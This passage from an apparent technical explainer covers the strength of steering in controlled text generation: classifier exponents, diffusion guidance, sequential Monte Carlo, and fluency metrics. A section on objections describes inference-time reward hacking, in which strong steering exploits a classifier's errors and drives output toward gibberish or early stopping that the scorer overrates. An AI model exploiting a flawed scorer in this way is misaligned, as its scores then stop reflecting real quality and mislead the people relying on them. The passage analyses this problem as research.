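The covariance on the right is positive when candidates with more of the property tend to score higher on the attribute, and negative when they tend to score lower. Fluency can therefore rise or fall as ω increases, and it can switch from one to the other.

In the example, perplexity dips slightly to 3.11 at ω = 1, then climbs to 4.98 at ω = 5 and 18.8 at ω = 30, as rarer words, and finally "superb", replace common ones. Yet "The film was superb" is a fluent sentence, so even a large divergence and a high perplexity don't prove that the text has got worse.

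A small divergence does limit the damage. By Pinsker's inequality, steering can't change the share of any kind of output by more than √(KL/2). In the example, the share of ungrammatical words can't rise by more than 27 percentage points at ω = 1 or 61 points at ω = 5. At ω = 30 the limit exceeds 100 points, so it no longer constrains the share. Finding the exponent at which real text deteriorates requires experiments.

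### Settings that resemble ω

The sampling temperature also acts as an exponent, but on the base model's probabilities. A temperature of 0.2 raises them to the fifth power, which concentrates the distribution on words that are already likely under the base model. Without a classifier, this gives "long" a probability of 0.93. Setting ω = 5 instead favors "good", because it concentrates the distribution on words the classifier scores highly.

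Two experiments with the same ω may steer differently if they use different sampling temperatures. If a program applies the temperature T after multiplying the two models' probabilities, it raises the whole product to the power 1/T. With ω = 5 and T = 0.5, the classifier's probability has an exponent of 10 and the base model's has an exponent of 2.

Another similar setting is a scale on the classifier's logits. A yes-or-no classifier computes a logit ℓ, which can be any number, and the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)) turns it into a probability. Multiplying the logit by k gives σ(kℓ), which is not the same as σ(ℓ)^ω. Here are both with a value of 5:

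| Next word | Classifier | Exponent ω = 5 | Logit scale k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0.50 | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| good | 0.80 | 0.644 | 0.500 |
| dull | 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| superb | 0.95 | 0.254 | 0.083 |

Scaling the logits turns both 0.80 and 0.95 into almost exactly 1, so "good" is again six times as probable as "superb", as in the base model. A score of 0.50 stays at 0.50 whatever the scale. Even an infinite k would only rule out "dull" and halve the weight of "long". An exponent, by contrast, still separates high scores from slightly higher ones. For scores near zero, scaling and the exponent have almost the same effect.

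The difference matters because an exponent is only a rough substitute for calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 really have the attribute. Suppose the correct scores for three words are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10, but an underconfident classifier gives 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. Multiplying its logits by about 11 restores all three scores. Raising its scores to the power of 11 restores the ratio of nine to one between the top and bottom words, but makes the ratio between the top and middle words 2.8 instead of 1.8.

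GeDi both scales the log odds inside the sigmoid, using the factor α/t from its length correction, and raises the resulting probability to the power ω.

### Why GeDi's exponent of 30 is milder than it looks

Because of the length correction, GeDi's exponent has much less effect on each token than its size suggests. Write ℓ_j for the logarithm of token j's likelihood ratio between the wanted and unwanted labels. GeDi's class posterior for a text of t tokens is then

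P = σ( (α/t) × (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_t) + b )

where b is the difference between the two class biases. The classifier adds ω log P to the candidate's score. The derivative of log σ(L) with respect to L is 1 − P, so a small change in the candidate's own log-likelihood ratio ℓ_t changes the score by about

ω (1 − P) α / t

times as much. This effective weight plays roughly the same role as the exponent that DExperts puts on its likelihood ratio. With α = 1, the value in the published version of GeDi, and illustrative values of t = 30, P = 0.5 and ω = 30, it comes to 0.5. That is less than a sixth of the 3.2 that Liu and colleagues used in DExperts for sentiment.

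In the earlier example, "The party was", the word "amazing" had a likelihood ratio of 9. At an effective weight of 0.5, GeDi should favor it over a neutral word by a factor of about √9 = 3, and the exact formula gives 2.9. Without the length correction, an exponent of 30 would make this factor (0.9/0.5)³⁰, or about 46 million.

The effective weight also falls as the text grows. These values assume that α = 1 and P = 0.5:

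| Tokens in the text, t | ω = 30 (sentiment) | ω = 150 (topics) | ω = 600 (weighting without the filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 150 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 250 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The very large weights in the first row of the table apply only to very short prompts, because the formula counts the prompt in t and a prompt of 150 characters, the minimum in GeDi's sentiment test, has about 30 tokens. The exponent of 600 is also less extreme than it looks, since by the 250th token it has about the same effect as an exponent of 1.2 on the likelihood ratio. In the *GeDi* preprint, the guide learns α during training, so the weights there may be larger or smaller.

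The factor 1 − P makes the next token count for more when the text has drifted toward the unwanted class. DExperts lacks this feedback. Because of these differences, how strongly one method steers at a given ω is a poor guide to how strongly another steers at the same ω.

### Why use an exponent above 1?

Plain Bayes' rule sometimes has almost no effect. Dathathri and colleagues tested it as a baseline for PPLM. They multiplied GPT-2's probabilities by those of their small sentiment classifier, with no exponent, and sampled from the five most probable tokens. An external classifier labeled 52.2% of the texts with the requested sentiment, the same share as for unsteered GPT-2. Human annotators found that sentiment in 18.9% of the texts, compared with 19.3% for unsteered GPT-2.

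Dathathri and colleagues also report human ratings separately for each sentiment, and these are less uniform. With steering, 22.2% of texts matched when the goal was positive and 15.6% when it was negative, compared with 3.7% and 34.8% without steering. These percentages depend on the pairings, so even large differences are hard to interpret.

The classifier's design probably explains much of the failure. It averages GPT-2's vectors over all the tokens so far, so after 20 tokens, the next candidate makes up only one twenty-first of the average. All the candidates then get similar scores, and multiplying every probability by nearly the same number changes little after rescaling. An exponent would magnify the small differences between the scores, along with any errors in them.

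A better classifier can make the exponent unnecessary, as FUDGE's couplets show. But even with a perfect classifier, a user who wants a glowing review needs an exponent above 1. At ω = 1, the steered model is meant to reproduce the base model's typical positive texts, including lukewarm ones. In the four-word example, the most probable word is still "long".

### The same exponent in image generation

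Image generators adopted the exponent for similar reasons. Diffusion models, a common type, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered these steps with a classifier trained on noisy images. Each step shifts the image x along s times the gradient of log p(y|x), where y is the wanted class and s is a chosen scale. Since s · log p(y|x) = log p(y|x)^s, scaling the gradient amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the power s.

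At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but they didn't look like that class to a person. At higher scales, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images looked like the intended class. Dhariwal and Nichol measured quality with FID, a distance between the generated images and real ones, where lower is better. Precision measures how realistic the images are, and recall measures how much of the variety in real images they cover.

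| Model | Scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without class labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with class labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

By Bayes' rule, guiding the unlabeled model at a scale of 1 should produce the same distribution as training a model with labels and using no guidance. In practice, the guided model had an FID of 33.03 and the model trained with labels had 10.94. The guided model probably did worse because the classifier was inaccurate or the sampling method only approximated Bayes' rule, not because the rule gives the wrong distribution. The classifier clearly overrated some images, giving a 50% probability to images that people could see were wrong.

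Results from the labeled model support the other reason for using a high exponent. The model already includes one factor of p(y|x), so a scale of 1 brings the total exponent to 2. This made the images more realistic but less varied, and improved the FID. At a scale of 10, precision rose further, but the images lost so much variety that the FID got worse.

### Recent theory of guidance strength

In images, a high exponent can exaggerate a class's features beyond anything in the training data, as well as select the clearest examples of the class. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived an exact formula for this exaggeration in a simplified case of classifier-free guidance, whose scale γ plays the role of ω. They represented the images that fit a prompt as several clusters around a common center, and the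 unprompted model's images as a single cluster at that center. They made the unprompted model simpler because, in practice, unprompted models produce much worse images than prompted ones.

The formula has two parts. One moves the clusters γ times as far from the center and spreads each one out, which exaggerates their distinctive features. The other reduces variety by shifting probability toward a single point, the image that the guided model would produce if it started from zero noise. In a one-dimensional example with clusters at −3 and 3 and γ = 3, the formula puts the peaks at about −8 and 8, where the original distribution has almost no probability. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the loss of variety has a limit, and they observe both effects in large image models.

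An image model can make a color brighter than in any training image, but a language model can't choose a token outside its vocabulary. For a single token, a high exponent therefore only narrows the choice, as He and colleagues found. Over a longer text, a language model can still exaggerate by using one superlative after another.

The same exponent can steer models that generate DNA, proteins and small molecules, as Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues showed in *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (2024). These models change one position in a sequence at a time. For each possible change, the method divides the predictor's probability of the desired property after the change by its probability before, then raises that ratio to the exponent.

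### Objections to a high exponent

Yang and Klein chose not to strengthen FUDGE in this way. They note that multiplying the classifiers' logits by a constant would be trivial but would depart from the Bayesian formula for p(x|a). They are literally describing a scale inside the sigmoid, but the objection applies equally to an exponent.

The Bayesian formula makes the output easy to describe. With ω = 1 and an accurate classifier, the steered model produces only those of the base model's texts that have the attribute, in the same relative proportions. With a higher exponent, features that correlate with a high classifier score also become more common. If enthusiastic reviews tend to be short and full of exclamation marks, the steered reviews will be shorter and have more exclamation marks than ordinary positive ones. The objection that a higher exponent departs from Bayes' rule is weaker when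 the classifier is known to be underconfident, because ω = 1 doesn't give p(x|a) in that case either.

A more serious risk is that a high exponent makes the model exploit the classifier's mistakes. Ho and Salimans (2022) observe in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that classifier guidance can be interpreted as an adversarial attack, a deliberate attempt to fool the classifier by following its gradient. This was one reason they looked for a method without a classifier. Weighted decoding doesn't follow a gradient, but it also favors whatever the classifier scores highest, even when the score is wrong.

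A classifier can look accurate in tests and still fail in this way. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a simple case in which a model almost always produces good outputs and the scorer overrates a few rare bad ones. Suppose that one text in a thousand is gibberish, and that the classifier gives the gibberish a score of 0.99 and everything else 0.60. A test on 500 ordinary texts would have a 61% chance of including no gibberish at all. The exponent multiplies the odds of gibberish by (0.99/0.60)^ω:

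| Exponent ω | Share of gibberish |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.2% |
| 13.8 | 50% |
| 30 | 99.97% |

The error is harmless at ω = 1 and still easy to miss at ω = 5, but it becomes dominant at some value above 10. A rise in the variance of the scores makes this sudden change possible.

Steering with a partly accurate classifier can improve text at first and then make it worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern for several ways of selecting text with an imperfect score. As selection gets stronger, the score and the KL divergence keep rising, but true quality rises and then falls. The paper calls the point where quality starts to fall the hacking threshold. The covariance rule explains why this happens. Raising the exponent improves quality as long as better texts tend to score higher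 among those the steered model now produces. Once the remaining differences in score come mostly from the classifier's errors, a higher exponent makes the text worse. Neither the score nor the KL divergence shows when this happens, so someone has to check the text itself.

The GeDi team met a mild version of the problem when a guide trained to recognize toxic text sometimes made GPT-2 stop in mid-sentence. The *GeDi* preprint suggests that the guide couldn't classify a text as harmless with high confidence until the text had ended, so ending early improved the score. The team fixed this by adding a bias of 2 in favor of "non-toxic". If P was 0.5 before, the bias raises it to 0.88, which cuts the effective weight of each token by about three-quarters. This also weakened the steering, so the team had to tighten the filter to compensate.

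More labels help only if they cover the right texts. In the simple case of rare bad outputs, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that labeling the base model's ordinary outputs takes far more labels than necessary, because those outputs rarely include the ones the scorer overrates. They instead have experts label samples from the model after it has been optimized against the scorer, with extra weight on its less likely outputs. They tested this on writing clinical notes and on a task designed to provoke flattery. Correcting the scorer with labels on the new samples reduced the model's exploitation of it, while labels on ordinary outputs did not. For steering, this suggests testing a classifier on text generated at the exponent that will be used.

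## Weighting each token is not weighting the whole text

Even with a perfect classifier, applying an exponent ω above 1 at every token generally produces a different mix of texts than applying it once to the finished text. The *whole-text target*, q_ω(x) ∝ p(x) p(a|x)^ω for finished texts x, gives the best trade-off between attribute score and KL divergence, but it is harder to sample from. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad move in recent work from choosing single tokens well toward controlling whole sequences.

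### The right weight for a prefix

To write a text from the whole-text target one token at a time, a program needs the total weight of all the finished texts that begin with each candidate prefix. Adding up p(x) p(a|x)^ω over every continuation gives

weight of a prefix = p(prefix) × V_ω(prefix), where V_ω(prefix) = E[p(a|finished text)^ω | prefix]

The average is over the base model's possible continuations. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) prove this for any non-negative score of a finished text in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, and call V the optimal *twist function*.

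At ω = 1, V is p(a|prefix), the forecast that FUDGE trains its classifier to make, so multiplying by the forecast at each token is exact. At other exponents, the order of operations matters. Token-by-token weighting averages the finished texts' scores and then raises the average to the power ω, but the correct weight requires raising each score to the power ω before averaging.

### A counterexample with two first tokens

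Suppose a text begins with A or B, each with probability 0.5 under the base model. After A, the classifier scores every finished text at 0.6. After B, a finished text scores 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 with probability 0.4. The forecasts are therefore 0.6 for A and 0.58 for B. At ω = 4 the correct weights are

V₄(A) = 0.6⁴ = 0.130

V₄(B) = 0.6 × 0.9⁴ + 0.4 × 0.1⁴ = 0.394

The whole-text target picks B 75% of the time. Token-by-token weighting gives A 0.6⁴ = 0.130 and B 0.58⁴ = 0.113, so it picks A 53% of the time.

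The forecast of 0.58 applies only if the base model finishes the text without steering. But steering continues after B, and at ω = 4 it leads to the 0.9 ending rather than the 0.1 ending 99.99% of the time, so B almost always produces a better text than A. Token-by-token weighting still avoids B because of the risk of the 0.1 ending, which the later steps would almost always prevent.

The gap widens as the exponent rises:

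| Exponent ω | Share of B, whole-text target | Share of B, token by token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 48.3% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 26.6% |

(GeDi's exponent of 30 acts on a length-corrected score, so the last row doesn't describe GeDi.)

Jensen's inequality gives the general rule. For ω above 1, the function s^ω curves upward, so the average of s^ω is at least as large as the average of s raised to the power ω. The two are equal only if every continuation has the same score. Token-by-token weighting therefore undervalues prefixes whose futures vary, and between 0 and 1 it overvalues them. If the scores after a prefix have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for modest variation

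V_ω(prefix) ≈ μ^ω × [1 + ω(ω − 1)/2 × (σ/μ)²]

For B at ω = 4, the bracket comes to 3.7, and the exact ratio is 3.5. The correction grows roughly with the square of the exponent. It usually matters most early in a text and shrinks as the ending becomes clear.

### Scoring complete texts

Rejection sampling samples exactly from the target distribution if it keeps each complete text with probability p(a|x)^ω, but it discards many texts. In the two-token example, at ω = 4 the program writes an average of 3.8 texts for each one it keeps, and at ω = 30 it writes 79. Real attributes can be far rarer. When Zhao and colleagues wanted stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic, rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

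Reranking fixes the amount of computation in advance. The program writes K complete texts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to p(a|x)^ω. The result approaches the whole-text target as K grows. The more common best-of-K rule takes the highest-scoring text. It does not sample from the target at any particular ω, but *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work showing that it comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence.

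Best-of-K can't move far from the base model without many samples. Its KL divergence from that model is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, which is 2.9 nats for 50 texts. Reaching 5 nats takes about 400 texts. The user also sees nothing until all K texts are complete, so the system can't show a long answer as the model writes it.

### Learning the value of a prefix

Controlled Decoding replaces the extra samples with a trained *value function*, a network that predicts from a prefix how much reward the finished text will earn if the base model completes it. Each step then samples from

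p(token | prefix) × exp(λ × value of prefix and token)

where λ sets the control strength. Mudgal and colleagues train the network in two ways. CD-FUDGE fits the value of every prefix to the reward that the finished text actually received. CD-Q fits it to the network's own average prediction one token later, and uses the real reward only at the end of the text.

This differs from the whole-text target, though the two look similar. If the reward is log p(a|x), as it is when Mudgal and colleagues train for helpful and harmless replies, and λ is ω, then the weight on a prefix is exp(ω × E[log p(a|x)]), which is the *geometric* mean of the future scores raised to the power ω. A geometric mean penalizes variation even more than the ordinary forecast does. For B it is 0.37, so at ω = 4 Controlled Decoding would choose B 13% of the time, compared with 47% for token-by-token weighting and 75% for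 the target. Even at ω = 1, it would choose B 38% of the time instead of 49%.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective defined one token at a time, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than optimizing over whole texts. Zhao and colleagues trace the inconsistency to this objective, which allows steering at the current token but assumes that the base model writes everything afterwards. *Q♯* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, proves with a two-branch example that Controlled Decoding can settle on the worse branch as the control strength grows. If that branch is also the rarer one under the base model, the method has both a lower reward and a higher KL divergence than the optimal rule.

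The approximation does have the practical advantage that its value function doesn't depend on λ, so one training run covers every control strength. The correct weight V_ω is a different function for each exponent ω, so it requires either a new network for each ω or, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, one network that takes ω as an input. In principle, a network that predicts the whole distribution of future scores, instead of their average, would also work, because V_ω can be computed from that distribution for any ω.

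Mudgal and colleagues also tried a compromise between steering each token and reranking whole texts. Blockwise Controlled Decoding samples K short continuations from the base model, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats. On a test that rewarded longer replies, with PaLM 2-XXS as the base model, it matched best-of-50 on both length and KL divergence using K = 6 and CD-Q's value function. Token-by-token steering did less well.

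The results were weaker for attributes that are harder to judge. On helpful and harmless replies, token-by-token steering barely improved on the other baselines. Blockwise selection improved on them substantially but still fell short of best-of-K. Part of the problem was that the value functions agreed with human preferences on only about 63% of test pairs, while the reward model used to train them agreed on 71%. Larger blocks generally gave a better balance of win rate and divergence. This fits the two-token example, since the more text the program generates before choosing, the less it depends on a forecast. But always keeping the top block does not sample from the whole-text target, and neither does best-of-K.

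### One resampling step by hand

*Sequential Monte Carlo* works on several unfinished texts at once and repeatedly shifts effort toward the promising ones. Statisticians call the unfinished texts particles. Each round has three steps:

1. Extend every particle by one token.
2. Weight each particle by how much its prospects have improved.
3. Draw a new set of particles at random from the old one, in proportion to the weights. Some particles disappear and others are duplicated.

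Suppose the program runs four particles in the two-token example at ω = 4. The base model has written one token in each, and two begin with A and two with B. The program weights them by V₄:

| Particle | First token | Weight | Chance per draw | Range for the random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0 to 0.124 |
| 2 | A | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.124 to 0.248 |
| 3 | B | 0.394 | 0.376 | 0.248 to 0.624 |
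| 4 | B | 0.394 | 0.376 | 0.624 to 1 |

It now draws four random numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.20, 0.41, 0.66 and 0.93. These select particles 2, 3, 4 and 4. Particle 1 disappears, particle 4 continues as two copies, and all four weights become equal again. The copies can still turn into different texts, because the base model draws their next tokens separately.

At the next token, each text's weight is its new V₄ divided by its old V₄. A text that began with A keeps a weight of 1. One that began with B gets 0.9⁴/0.394 = 1.67 if it turns out well and 0.00025 if it turns out badly, so the next draw almost certainly removes the failures.

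The prefix weights needn't be exact. If the program had used the token-by-token weight of 0.58⁴ for B, the good endings would have received a weight of 5.8 at the next step instead of 1.67, which would have made up for the low earlier weight. With enough particles, the result still approaches the whole-text target because the last weight uses the finished text's real score. But poor early weights may eliminate every particle that would have ended well, and later weights can't restore them.

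Duplicated particles also share an opening, which reduces variety, so programs often resample only when the weights are very unequal. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 3.2 for the four particles in the table, so a program that resamples when it falls below a third of the number of particles would not resample yet.

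### Learned twists

Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate V from the base model's samples. Their contrastive method raises the network's output on prefixes taken from texts weighted toward the target and lowers it on prefixes the network currently scores too high. The network's outputs, called twists, supply the weights for resampling and can also steer each token directly by multiplying the base model's probabilities.

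Zhao and colleagues measured how close a steered model comes to its target by estimating the KL divergence between the two distributions in both directions. In one task, GPT-2 medium continued "I bought this" as a one-star review. In another, a small story model generated 15 tokens meant to lead naturally into 10 given ones. The table shows the divergence in nats, first from the steered distribution to the target, then in reverse. All the methods generated single texts without resampling.

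| Method | One-star reviews | Filling a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Twists, contrastive training | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Twists, FUDGE's training loss | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPG | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Fine-tuning, PPO | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

DPG and PPO are reinforcement-learning methods that train the language model itself. The contrastive twists came closest to the target for reviews, but DPG did best for filling gaps, where exact samples from the target were available for training.

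These experiments used an exponent of 1, at which FUDGE's rule is exact in principle. The difference between the two twist methods therefore measures how well each network learned the forecast, not the error introduced by using a different exponent. Zhao and colleagues also generated a story at an exponent of 10, but only as an illustration, because they had no exact samples to compare it with.

In their test with the rare toxic stories, resampling made a noticeable difference only when the base model proposed the tokens. In that case, reweighting complete texts generally found no stories above the threshold, while resampling with learned twists eventually gave nearly exact samples. When the twists also steered the choice of each token, the program needed orders of magnitude fewer particles, with or without resampling. Good enough twists therefore make the extra particles unnecessary, but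 someone has to train them for each attribute and exponent.

### Resampling with rules and tests

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) avoids that training by using programs as scorers. A grammar checker limits which tokens may come next, and slower checks, such as running unfinished code on a test case, score the particles.

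Their method also corrects for the steering of individual tokens. Write F for whatever score steers the tokens. At each step the program computes

L(prefix) = Σ p(token | prefix) × [F(prefix and token) / F(prefix)]

and multiplies the particle's weight by it. If F is the correct V_ω, L is always 1 and the weights never change. If F is the forecast raised to the power 4, L is 3.5 after B and 1 after A. Multiplying the token-by-token shares of 47% and 53% by these numbers and rescaling gives 75% and 25%, the whole-text target. The correction costs almost nothing, because the program has to compute this sum anyway to turn the weighted scores into probabilities.

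Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten particles. In three of the tasks, they used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 to translate a described goal into a formal planning language, write drug-like molecules in a chemical notation, and turn questions into database queries. They scored the goals and queries by accuracy and the molecules by a standard measure of drug-likeness.

| Method | Goals | Molecules | Queries |
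|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.531 |
| Grammar applied at each token | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.559 |
| Same, with corrected weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.597 |
| Full method, with extra checks and resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.620 |

On a fourth task, writing data-analysis code with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the full method raised accuracy from 0.213 to 0.407.

Most of the improvement on goals and molecules comes from the extra checks and from resampling, which the token-by-token baseline lacks. The third row isolates the weight correction, which brings modest gains. The error corrected here also differs from the one in the two-token example. A grammar check returns 0 or 1, so applying an exponent to the result has no effect. The error arises because the check accepts any prefix that *could* become valid, without estimating how likely that is. Loula and colleagues suspect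 that the bias is milder in these formal languages than in ordinary prose, where earlier work found it more severe.

On three of the four tasks, the full method did at least as well as the same method without resampling, with a tenth as many particles. The main overhead, besides running the extra particles, was the slower checks, which rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token. The number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution used to propose texts, so at a high exponent, ten particles may be far too few unless the proposals are already close to the target.

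### Computing the future exactly

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, simplify the base model and the classifier enough to calculate the average over all futures directly. They train a *hidden Markov model* to imitate the base model. A hidden Markov model moves between a fixed number of hidden states, and the probability of each token depends only on the current state. The classifier must be a product of one weight per token, p(a|x) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × …, with every weight between 0 and 1.

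The program starts at the end of the text and works backwards. Suppose the hidden model has only two states, calm and angry, and stays in the same state with probability 0.9. Tokens have an average weight of 0.99 in the calm state and 0.80 in the angry one. With one token left to write, the expected weight from the calm state is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.971, and from the angry state it is 0.819. With two tokens left, the program multiplies each possible next state's average weight by the result it has just computed for that state:

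calm: 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.971 + 0.1 × 0.80 × 0.819 = 0.931

angry: 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.971 + 0.9 × 0.80 × 0.819 = 0.686

It computes these numbers once and reuses them for every text. During generation it only has to estimate how likely each state is after each candidate token, average the stored numbers using those likelihoods, and multiply by the weights of the tokens already written. Weng and colleagues report that this adds about 10% to the time per token. A new attribute requires only a new list of token weights. They fitted such lists for 76 fictional characters, in about three seconds each.

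TRACE multiplies by the forecast itself, which corresponds to ω = 1, but a classifier of this form would also make it easy to use other exponents. A product raised to a power is the product of the powers, so replacing each w with w^ω and repeating the backward pass would give V_ω exactly under the hidden Markov model. A value function or FUDGE's classifier can't be converted so simply.

The drawback is that the classifier is crude. A product of token weights ignores word order, so it gives "not good, bad" the same score as "not bad, good". The hidden Markov model also retains information about the prefix only through its probabilities for the current state. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that real attributes don't fully factor into token weights. They still report that their method avoids toxic text better than GeDi and FUDGE, whose neural classifiers can take the order of words in the prefix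 into account. For that attribute, at least, looking ahead with a simple classifier seems to work better than judging the prefix with a sophisticated one.

### Text that is not written left to right

Discrete diffusion language models fill in or change tokens in varying order. Nisonoff and colleagues apply the exponent at every change, so their method is also exact only at an exponent of 1. At other exponents, the order of the changes affects the result.

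In the two-token example, the result of steering depends on which position the model fills in first. Let the second token be "g" with probability 0.6 or "b" with probability 0.4, whatever the first token is. Texts beginning with A still score 0.6, "Bg" scores 0.9 and "Bb" scores 0.1. If the model fills in the first position first, steering at ω = 4 produces B 47% of the time, as before. If it fills in the second position first, the forecast scores are 0.75 for "g" and 0.35 for "b". Steering then produces "g" 97% of the time, and the first token is B in 84% of those texts, so B appears in 81% of all texts. Weighting the whole text would produce B 75% of the time in either order.

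The second order produces the opposite error for the same reason. The futures of "b" vary more, relative to their average, than those of "g", so token-by-token weighting gives "b" too little weight. Nearly all the "b" texts that remain after steering begin with A. He and colleagues' result that guidance leaves the proportions among a class's own tokens unchanged applies to a single token, which has no filling order. For longer texts, changing the filling order at a fixed exponent may also change how strongly the model steers.

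## Measuring the trade-off between control and fluency

To find the control strength at which steering starts to damage text, researchers generate samples at several strengths and measure control and fluency at each. The result depends heavily on which measures they choose, because every common measure gives high scores to some kinds of bad text.

### Measuring control

The standard measure of control is attribute accuracy, which the GeDi paper calls label fidelity. The ranking of methods can depend on which classifier judges the texts. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran three sentiment classifiers on the same GeDi texts and got accuracies of 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0%. GeDi beat Prior CTG, a system that steers GPT-2 with learned input vectors, on the first two classifiers but trailed it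 by 11 points on the third.

The first two classifiers learned sentiment from film reviews, as GeDi's guide did, while the third learned it from Yelp reviews of businesses. The third also assigns one label too rarely. On labeled Yelp reviews, it was right 98.0% of the time when it assigned that label, but it missed more than a quarter of the reviews that deserved it. That label was probably "positive", since researchers usually report these figures for the positive class, and GeDi did worse on positive texts than on negative ones. Combining several classifiers reduces such biases, but the ranking then depends on how they are combined. GeDi ranks third by average accuracy and first by majority vote.

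Accuracy also means little without the accuracy expected from random guessing, especially when a text must have two attributes at once. Researchers often average the two accuracies, which can make chance performance look like partial control. Multi CTG, a system that combines sentiment with topic, averaged 37.5%. It got the sentiment right 50.1% of the time with two options, and the topic 24.9% of the time with four. Both were right in 12.5% of its texts, the same rate as random choice would give.

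### Measuring fluency

Repetitive text gets good perplexity scores, as the experiments with PPLM and FUDGE showed. Averaging can distort the measure further, because a single strange text can have an enormous perplexity. If 99 texts score 30 and one scores 100,000, the average is about 1,030. Outliers like this may explain some of the extreme averages that Lorandi and Belz report, such as 1,911 for text from Falcon 40B Instruct.

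Perplexity also penalizes rare words that fit perfectly well. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for this by comparing each word's probability in context with its overall frequency:

SLOR = [log p(x) − log u(x)] / N

Here p(x) is the text's probability under a scoring model, u(x) is the product of its tokens' probabilities without any context, and N is the number of tokens. Each token therefore adds the logarithm of how many times more probable the context makes it. These invented numbers show how the two measures treat three words:

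| Word | Probability in context | Overall frequency | Surprise, which raises perplexity | Contribution to SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Apt but rare word | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Rare word in a long repetition | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 13.7 |

SLOR favors rare words that fit their context, which perplexity penalizes. But it shares perplexity's main weakness, which is that it can give repetitive text the best score. In Lorandi and Belz's topic test, CTRL had the best perplexity (17.9) and the best SLOR (15.0), although its texts were by far the most repetitive.

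On sentiment, perplexity and SLOR had a correlation of −0.98 among the specialized systems. Perfect agreement would be −1, because low perplexity and high SLOR are both good. With the prompted models included, the correlation was only −0.07. Lorandi and Belz attribute the weaker correlation to SLOR's correction for word frequency. Another possible cause is that SLOR averages logarithms, so one strange text affects it much less than it affects perplexity.

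*Distinct-n* measures repetition directly. It is the number of different sequences of n words divided by the total number of such sequences. "The film was the film was" has six words, three of them different, so its Distinct-1 is 0.5. It has five pairs of neighboring words, three of them different, so its Distinct-2 is 0.6. CTRL's Distinct-2 was 4.2% in the topic test, while every other system scored above 30%.

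Part of that gap may come from length, because longer texts reuse more words. CTRL could write up to 256 tokens, GeDi 100 and PPLM 50. Distinct-n is useful for detecting repetition but can't establish that text makes sense, because random words would also score very well. When Liu and colleagues used PPLM to steer text toward negative sentiment, the text's perplexity rose to 181.8, yet its Distinct-2 was 0.87, slightly above the 0.84 of unsteered GPT-2.

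Human readers can judge whether text makes sense, but they often disagree about fluency. In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) had three people rate each text. Agreement on whether a text had the attribute ranged from 0.56 to 0.85 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on fluency, rated on a five-point scale, was only 0.30 to 0.41. Small differences in average fluency are therefore weak evidence that one method produces more fluent text than another.

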